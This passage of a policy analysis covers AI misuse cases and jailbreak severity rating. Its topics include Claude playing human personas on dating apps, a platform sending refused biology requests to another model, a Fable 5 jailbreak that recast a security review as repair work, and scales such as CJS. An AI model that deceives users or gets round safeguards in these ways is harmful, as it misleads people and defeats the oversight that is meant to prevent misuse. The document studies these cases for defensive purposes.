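The dating apps caused large-scale harm without a jailbreak. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. The app studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The studio had no refusal to overcome, so better resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented the harm.

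The biology platform served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. After a classifier blocked work on making a virus more dangerous, Anthropic investigated and found that the platform's developer had built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Another researcher, who was studying bird flu, used only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic thinks the help this researcher received was mostly clerical. It doesn't allege that any of these scientists meant harm.

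A safeguard can reduce uplift even when the user switches to a weaker model, but it may achieve little if another company's model is just as capable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly seemed to use several models.

The case that looks most like a laboratory test is an AI company's search for a way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger operation to train its own model. This is good evidence that some attackers search systematically. It is weaker evidence about criminals or terrorists, who may have neither the staff for such a search nor a need for it.

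Single-message benchmarks poorly reflect how attackers use AI in cyber cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80 percent misused Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks by itself. The median account used AI for 16 attack techniques, so its owner needed help with many parts of an operation.

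The attackers also don't look much like the novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The Yemeni group already had weapons expertise and hardware. Boko Haram's ordinary fighters may be novices, but trained colleagues wrote the prompts for them, and they had foreign specialists to consult.

Replacing an account also seems fairly easy for organised users. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, its operator was back within days, which is close to the three days per account assumed for Larch. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Closing an account whose key was stolen also cuts off the customer, and the hacker can switch to another stolen key.

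### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases to publish and that they aren't typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly covers scams and covert influence campaigns. Counting the cases of each type would show what the companies chose to publish, which may differ greatly from what attackers do most.

The 832 accounts are a much larger sample, but Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. They rated 33 percent as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. They take the increase as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The selection could also have raised these percentages, since someone who runs an agent inside a victim's network probably leaves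 more detail than someone who asks a few questions. The analysis sorts accounts by what they used the model for, so it can't show how many needed a jailbreak.

The way companies find cases also biases the records. The investigation of the biology platform began when a classifier blocked a request. An attacker who never triggers a safeguard is less likely to be noticed, so the records probably overrepresent people whose attempts failed at least once. Outside tips help correct this. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a research group, and of a political campaign in Kenya from OpenAI.

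Each company also sees mainly its own service. Google sees somewhat more because its Mandiant business investigates break-ins at other organisations, and Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on that work. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to attack a flaw before the software's maker can fix it) and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. An investigation that starts from the attack can uncover the use of any model, including a downloaded one. But investigators who don't have the attacker's conversations with the model may be unable to tell whether it refused any requests.

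Misuse of downloaded models is the largest gap in these records. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave expected misuse to move to open-weight models if all US developers adopted the best safeguards. Companies would then report less misuse even if the total stayed the same.

Published cases also rarely include the total number of users or sessions they were drawn from. A partial exception is Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered a defined group and period, it gives a better sense of proportion than the hand-picked cases do, but it still doesn't provide a rate of misuse.

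### Figures that would help

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Companies could add figures from their own logs.

One record of real misuse is the number of harmful requests an account made before the company closed it, with refusals and answers counted separately. The experts in the threat model for Larch needed 40 answers to finish their project. If accounts typically got 60 harmful answers before the company closed them, the closures would come too late to stop such a project. If they typically got three, an attacker would need more than a dozen accounts.

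The other is the share of harmful sessions that involved a jailbreak. To estimate it, a company has to examine a random sample of all sessions, including those its monitoring didn't flag. Suppose Larch's provider checks 200,000 sessions and finds 40 in which the model gave harmful help.

| How the user got the help | Harmful sessions | Already flagged by monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 26 | 18 |
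| Used a jailbreak | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

Jailbreaks account for 35 percent of the harmful sessions, with a 95 percent interval from about 22 to 50 percent. They account for only 14 percent of the flagged sessions, because disguises that got past the model often got past the monitoring too. A report based on flagged sessions would therefore greatly understate the importance of jailbreaks. In the sample, most of the harmful help went to people who just asked, so Larch's makers might prevent more of it by improving refusals of plain requests than by blocking another jailbreak technique.

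Such a sample requires a person or an automated system to examine the conversations of many innocent users. It would also miss customers whose contracts prevent the provider from keeping their data. The biology platform used this kind of contract to hide its requests.

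## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and severity scales

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two commercial AI models because of a reported jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The people who had seen the evidence disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to rate its severity. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since proposed severity scales.

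### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, was only for partners doing defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

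On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

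The controls barred foreign nationals from the models, even inside the US. As Kahn reports in *‘Fix this code’* (2026), the ban would have covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier.

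### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security. She describes the experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers recast the request as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

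The experiment is good evidence that Fable's safeguards depended on how a user worded the request. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so, as Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. But the experiment is much weaker evidence of danger, because publicly known flaws are already available to attackers and a planted flaw may be easy to find.

The government seems to have been more worried about the underlying model than about these particular flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities, any weakness in them could look alarming. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company had dismissed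 the jailbreak as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials.

Anthropic judged the finding by what the technique produced. It reported that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had unblocked only routine defensive work.

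Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass at all. Defenders need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter said that other models, some of them Chinese, could review code in a similar way.

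Anthropic's tests are strong evidence about the software flaws described in the report, because a jailbreak adds little if a small, cheap model gives the same answer. But they don't show what the same technique would do with harder code. Testers could choose flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't, then see whether the reworded request gets Fable to find them. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Moussouris's account describes such a test. Kahn notes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, didn't unlock what had made Mythos notable, its ability to find several flaws and chain them into an attack by itself.

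The published evidence gave the government good reason to ask for urgent testing, but poor reason to make Anthropic withdraw both models within hours. The other companies that called may have had stronger evidence, but they haven't published it. The jailbreak also doesn't easily explain why the government included Mythos, since getting past Fable's safeguards reveals little about a product with fewer safeguards and only vetted users.

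### The safety margin

Anthropic called the finding a "borderline case" because of the way it sets its classifiers. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity tasks in four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to known defenders |
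| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The Amazon experiment is hard to place in this table. Repairing a known flaw is benign, and finding a flaw that Haiku could also find is low-risk. But a script that shows how to exploit a flaw could count as exploit development, which is high-risk, or as a test of whether the repair worked. The same script could serve either purpose, depending on who ran it and against whose computers. Anthropic's description of the whole finding as routine defensive work therefore depends partly on the researchers' good intentions, which the classifier couldn't verify.

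Most of the blocked low-risk requests fall within the safety margin. Suppose Larch's classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests that score 70 or more are mostly harmful. If the classifier blocks requests that score 40 or more, instead of 70 or more, the safety margin is 30 points wide.

Suppose someone finds a way of rewording requests that lowers every score by 20 points. Without the margin, this unblocks requests that used to score from 70 to 89, most of which are harmful, whereas with the margin it unblocks those that used to score from 40 to 59, most of which are harmless. The jailbreak is equally strong in both cases, but the margin makes it a minor one. A technique that lowered scores by 50 points would still unblock harmful requests despite the margin.

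The margin can be expensive. Imagine that Larch receives 100,000 coding requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Classifier blocks from | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 100 |
| 40 | 4 | 2,000 |

The wider setting stops 16 more harmful requests and blocks 1,900 more harmless ones, or about 119 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests could lead to an attack on a hospital, but not if a free model would answer them anyway. Anthropic gave Fable a much larger margin than any of its earlier models, and the open letter said security specialists were joking on launch day about the aggressive safeguards.

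### What the new classifier cost

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the answer may contain some information but too little detail to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that both were extremely strong.

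The 99 percent figure covers one technique and, as with the Larch repair, doesn't measure how the classifier handles new variants. FAR.AI's July search found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but it could easily have missed a narrow one like Amazon's.

Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the reported technique, but was apparently right about that weakening.

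When Fable's classifiers block a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore usually means a weaker answer. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on severity scales, reports that its author was moved to Opus 4.8 for asking Fable about jailbreak research.

The best available figure for the performance loss comes from a later release. In September, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which again share the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cyber safeguards lowered Fable's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. This figure reflects all of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the June classifier reduced performance.

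The fallback also complicates jailbreak reports. paddo adds that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the new release, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Such an attacker has broken the safeguards of a service sold as Fable but gets only the older model's abilities. A report therefore needs to include the name of the model that answered.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

Anthropic argued that the dispute had exposed the lack of a common standard for deciding which jailbreaks developers should fix first and when governments should act. The company is drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

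| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | It gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
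| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in attacking computers, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A technique might take a prompting expert a week to apply and still produce something that a top hacker couldn't. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken Larch lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones.

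The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. Two rules modify the sum.

- If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.
- The assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with other known ones.

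Suppose, for illustration, that each criterion is scored from 0 to 4 and that totals of 1 to 4 mean Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 16 Critical. Anthropic's cut-offs may differ.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

The draft includes the Log4Shell example from the first section, in which someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and an estimated 10 percent of all digital assets were vulnerable. Anthropic sets two versions of the example in December 2021 and one in the present. The scores in this table are illustrative, and so is the choice to vary how widely people know the technique.

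| | December 2021, technique kept secret | December 2021, technique public | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 6 | 10 | – |
| Calculated level | Medium | High | None |

Breadth is zero in 2021 because the imagined technique finds only one flaw, so the secret discovery of one of the most dangerous software flaws ever found gets only a Medium rating from the sum. The assessor would have to use the power to raise the level. Anthropic's first reason for doing so is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, which fits this case almost exactly. For the worst narrow jailbreaks, the rating depends more on the assessor's judgement than on the formula.

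The score drops to zero today because the baseline has moved. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such changes, as it notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice. A CJS level therefore needs a date, just as the baseline of an uplift study does.

### Scoring the Amazon report

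The draft can also show where Anthropic and the government disagreed. The scores for the government's concern are a guess at how a worried official might have filled in the form.

| | Anthropic's account | The government's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models produced the same results | 3: it reaches parts of Mythos that other models can't match |
| Breadth | Not scored | 2: it worked on several flaws |
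| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 2: the request is simple, but the rest took manual work |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4: other people could easily think of it |
| Total | – | 11 |
| Level | None | High |

Nearly all of the disagreement is about whether the capability gain was zero. If the official lowered that score from 3 to 1, the total would be 9, which is still High. If Anthropic raised its score from 0 to 1 and accepted the official's other three scores, its rating would rise from None to High. At least with these cut-offs, a small change in judgement at the bottom of one criterion can move the rating by three levels. The rule against lowering a level makes that increase hard to undo, so a developer has a strong incentive to argue for zero.

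Discoverability is also hard to score. Amazon reported the technique privately, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps private scores zero. But this one was so simple that it might as well have been public, and public techniques get full marks. A zero would lower the government's total to 7 and the rating to Medium. Moussouris settled the question a few days after the controls began by publishing the wording of the request, which made the technique public.

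Her own reading doesn't fit the form, because CJS measures only what attackers gain. Two jailbreaks can have the same level even if fixing one would affect almost nobody and fixing the other would interrupt thousands of programmers. A developer deciding what to do needs an estimate of how much a fix would disrupt users as well as the CJS level.

### Other ways to score a jailbreak

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system, which is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble the first three CJS criteria, and ease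 of deployment might also cover some of the fourth.

CNAS had suggested four different criteria in June. "Unlocks" resembles capability gain, and "diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. "Universality" also depends on whether a technique works across unrelated domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas CJS covers only cyberattacks.

CNAS's fourth criterion, "depth", has no direct equivalent in CJS. It measures whether the jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer agentic work.

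0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of AI jailbreaks, uses a 0-to-10 scale called JEF. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, JEF ranks techniques by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the output is. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* lists seven test topics that cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, gene editing and copyright. For each topic, a scoring module gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produced. 0DIN accepts a submission for payment if it scores at least 70 percent.

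None of JEF's seven topics covers cyber, so it would give little information about the Amazon finding. A technique's JEF score also rises if it works on the models of six companies, because six companies have to fix it. Its CJS score may fall if an attacker can get the same help from another widely available model, because the attacker gains less. JEF suits a programme that has to compare many submissions quickly, but counting prohibited content doesn't show whether the answer is correct or adds to what an attacker already had.

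OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to Resilient Cyber, version 0.8 covers AI weaknesses in general, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents, but focuses first on the main security risks of AI agents. It gives each weakness a numerical score that reflects its severity and how easily an attacker can exploit it.

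| Scale | What it rates | Main criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS draft | Cyber jailbreaks | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Level 0 to 4 |
| Frontier Model Forum's proposal | Jailbreaks | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment | A CVSS-style rating |
| CNAS's criteria | Jailbreaks in any domain | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | An assessment to guide the government's response |
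| JEF | Jailbreak techniques | Models and vendors affected, range of subjects, danger of output | 0 to 10 |
| AIVSS | AI weaknesses in general | Severity, exploitability | A numerical score |

A JEF score of 7 and a CJS-3 rating can't be converted into each other, and neither can be compared with a CVSS score. Resilient Cyber warns that if every developer and regulator adopts a separate scale, security teams will waste time translating between them, as they did before CVSS became common.

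### Adding unlike scores

Adding the four scores can give very different jailbreaks the same level. Suppose testers find two in Larch.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |
| Level | Medium | Medium |

Jailbreak A gives experts help they couldn't get elsewhere with one kind of target. Jailbreak B gives anyone who searches for it a little help with several tasks. The API and chat jailbreaks in the threat model for Larch differ in much the same way, and expected losses there were five times as high for the API jailbreak as for the chat jailbreak.

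There is a reasonable defence of adding. If one extra point on any criterion multiplies the risk by the same factor *c*, the risk is proportional to

*c*^gain × *c*^breadth × *c*^ease × *c*^discoverability = *c*^total

Two jailbreaks with the same total then carry the same risk, and each level is several times more serious than the last, as Anthropic intends. This requires the factor to be the same for all four criteria, and Anthropic gives no evidence that it is. If a point of capability gain multiplied the risk by ten and a point on any other criterion doubled it, Jailbreak A would have a relative risk of 10⁴ × 2² = 40,000 and Jailbreak B 10 × 2⁵ = 320. Jailbreak A would be 125 times as dangerous as Jailbreak B, even though both have the same CJS level.

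Assessors can reduce the problem by publishing the four scores along with the level, so readers can apply their own weights. They can also raise the level of Jailbreak A, but this works only if they notice the problem, and it makes ratings from different assessors harder to compare.

### Where the model is running

Resilient Cyber argues that the CJS criteria leave out the setting in which a model is used. The same technique might work on a customer-service chatbot and on an agent that can change a company's production systems. The attacker gets some text from the chatbot, but may be able to shut down the business through the agent.

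Developers can reply that they have to rate a technique before they know everywhere customers will use the model. They could publish a general severity level and let each customer adjust it for the data and tools its deployment can reach. CVSS works in a similar way, but Resilient Cyber says that most organisations never made the adjustment and expects the same with jailbreaks. A developer could make the adjustment easier by publishing two or three levels, such as one for chat, one for an agent that can only read files and one for an agent that can run code. CNAS's depth criterion would supply part of the information needed to set these levels.

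### Developers who grade themselves

A developer that rates a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low score. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models and chose the outside expert who reviewed the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a broader pattern in which developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards.

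Excluding developers would also be a mistake, because they can run the model with its safeguards off, examine the logs and see which layer failed. In an emergency, they can usually do this faster than anyone else. They can also be right to dispute a rating, and Anthropic's claim about weaker models was specific enough for others to test. Developers should therefore supply evidence and a first score, and someone without a financial interest should check that score, especially the capability gain, since a zero for capability gain ends the scoring.

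Resilient Cyber would prefer an industry-wide organisation such as OWASP to own the scale. The article's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in that outcome. The other founding members of AIVSS include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

The two sides may not accept an outside expert as neutral, either. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed the dispute. The review would have been harder to dismiss as partisan if both sides had agreed on a reviewer before any jailbreak occurred.

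### What CVSS failed to predict

Software companies have used CVSS for nearly two decades, so its record is the best available evidence of how a severity scale works in practice. Resilient Cyber criticizes that record, citing research that found teams who choose which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone do no better than if they chose at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and adopted a decision framework called SSVC.

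Attackers may never exploit a severe flaw. CVSS rates how bad a flaw would be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. EPSS fills part of this gap by estimating the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features of the flaw and of recent attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work.

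The CJS draft is somewhat better placed than CVSS was to predict misuse, because it considers ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how likely an attack is. But nobody has tested whether CJS scores do predict misuse. EPSS depends on extensive records of real attacks on software, and the public records of AI misuse are too few and too selective to support anything similar. If developers logged the CJS level of each known jailbreak and later counted how many accounts had used it, they could start to find out whether a CJS-3 jailbreak leads to more harm than a CJS-2.

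Severity scores may be useful even if they predict attacks poorly. Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect and values the scale mainly as a common way for companies and governments to communicate. A scale can help them communicate by requiring them to state their assumptions. In June, an official who entered a 3 for capability gain would have had to name the ability that Fable had revealed and weaker models lacked, and Anthropic could have tested that claim directly.

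### Linking severity to a response

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It hasn't made a similarly specific promise for lower levels. Without a set response for each level, a severity scale doesn't settle the hardest decision, which in June was whether to patch Fable or withdraw it.

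CNAS wants the US government to prepare for that decision with a permanent process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from several companies, and rate its severity. They would also meet with AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

Reproducing the attack on several companies' models is the most useful of these steps for a case like Fable's. The export-control letter came less than 24 hours after Amazon's call, and Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and its partners. But the most important comparison was trying the same tasks on eight other models. An agency that already had access to those models could probably have done a rough version within a day, giving officials some evidence about capability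 gain before they acted.

CNAS acknowledges that such a process wouldn't make the decision for the government, and officials could still ignore a low rating. It also wants the response to match the severity. From mildest to strictest, the options are patching a single jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access entirely. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

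These options have to exist before an incident. The export controls applied only to foreign nationals, so in principle US citizens could have kept using Fable. But Anthropic couldn't tell which users were US citizens, so it shut Fable down for everyone.

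## What developers publish and how outsiders report

Few jailbreaks lead to a government order. To learn how well a model resists jailbreaks, customers and researchers usually rely on its system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders who find a jailbreak also depend on the developer, which decides whether to accept their report and often what they may tell others.

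### What the system cards report

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. The table compares their jailbreak tests with OpenAI's and with the Grok 4.20 tests that xAI (2026), now SpaceXAI, described in April. It also includes DeepSeek as a developer that releases its weights, using test results from FAR.AI instead of the company's own. A dash marks a gap in the comparison, and the developer may still have done that part of the test.

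| Model | Testers and access | Time or attempts | Domains | Success criterion and answer quality | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Anthropic; the UK's AISI for Fable 5 | AISI took hours for single exchanges, days for long agentic tasks | Extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 all got answers from the weaker fallback model | A new classifier for Fable 5, after release |
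| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and outside testers; Astra's cyber test left out production safeguards | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for Sol | Cybersecurity | Astra refused 91.5% of requests, which doesn't measure answer quality | OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported on Sol before release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, plus independent outside safety testing | – | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological harm | Google assesses severity as well as robustness | – |
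| Grok 4.20 | xAI; outside testers had an early version | Single-message templates | Several, mainly catastrophic risks | The model answers a request it would previously have refused | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI, through DeepSeek's API | One old public jailbreak, unchanged | – | The model answered every harmful request | DeepSeek had not blocked the old jailbreak |

These results can't be ranked against each other because hours of expert work, hours of computing and a refusal rate are different kinds of measurement. Even two figures in hours can cover different subjects, and Davies found that the same model can take far longer to jailbreak on one subject than on another.

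According to xAI, Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. FAR.AI later found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in an early version of Grok 4.5. These results don't contradict each other, because the models differ, but FAR.AI also searched more widely and included follow-up messages. xAI's success criterion is good because it excludes requests that the model would have answered without a jailbreak. But xAI's templates cover only single messages, and FAR.AI didn't test the released version, so neither test shows how well the released model would resist jailbreaks in a long conversation.

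OpenAI states in Astra's system card that the model resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, including over longer tasks. The company bases this claim on offline tests and on internal and external attacks followed by repairs. To check how much the repairs contributed, an outsider would need to know which attacks worked before the repairs and which still worked afterwards.

Google's reporting seems to have improved. In 2025 Fortune reported criticism of the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came late and lacked details of attempts to trick the model into dangerous answers. The expert it quoted thought Google might not have finished its safety tests before release, or might be holding back the results until the model was available to everyone. The Argon report has separate sections on how Google assesses jailbreak severity and on robustness in each of two domains.

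### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), from FAR.AI, argues that developers must publish results from tests both with and without safeguards, because either result alone can hide a serious weakness. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for an attacker if the safeguards failed, while attacking it with safeguards in place shows how well they hold.

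Suppose testers give three versions of Larch the same 100 dangerous tasks.

| Version | Completed without safeguards | Completed under attack, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Current Larch | 60 | 3 |
| Next Larch | 90 | 3 |
| Small Larch | 4 | 3 |

A developer that published only the last column would make the three versions look equally safe. The next Larch would do the most damage if someone stole its weights or found a universal jailbreak. Small Larch's safeguards prevent only one of the four tasks it can do. That matters little now, but relying on the same safeguards for a stronger model would be a mistake.

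FAR.AI tried this kind of comparison on four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated their capability from chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
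| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

FAR.AI set cut-offs of 60 percent for accuracy and 20 percent for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both and looked like a serious concern. o1 looked safe to offer through an API as long as OpenAI protected its weights, and the other two might have been safe even with wider access. FAR.AI calls the cut-offs arbitrary, and lowering the accuracy cut-off to 50 percent would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same group as o1. The compliance test seems to have used no jailbreaks, so it probably understates what an attacker could have obtained.

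At the time, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and FAR.AI found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term.

Definitions matter because a developer can remove some safeguards and leave others. OpenAI's 91.5 percent for Astra comes from a model with trained refusals but no production safeguards, so it fits neither column of the Larch table. Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, is also an intermediate case. Organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply to use its latest version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

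Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes biology results for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the equivalent test of Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed. However, no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures help show what Fable's biology safeguards have to protect, but only attacks on Fable can show how well those safeguards work. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to explain what result would have triggered its next biology threshold.

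Omitting the configuration can mislead ordinary users too. When Fable 5 returned in July, people complained that it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmark company found within a day that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

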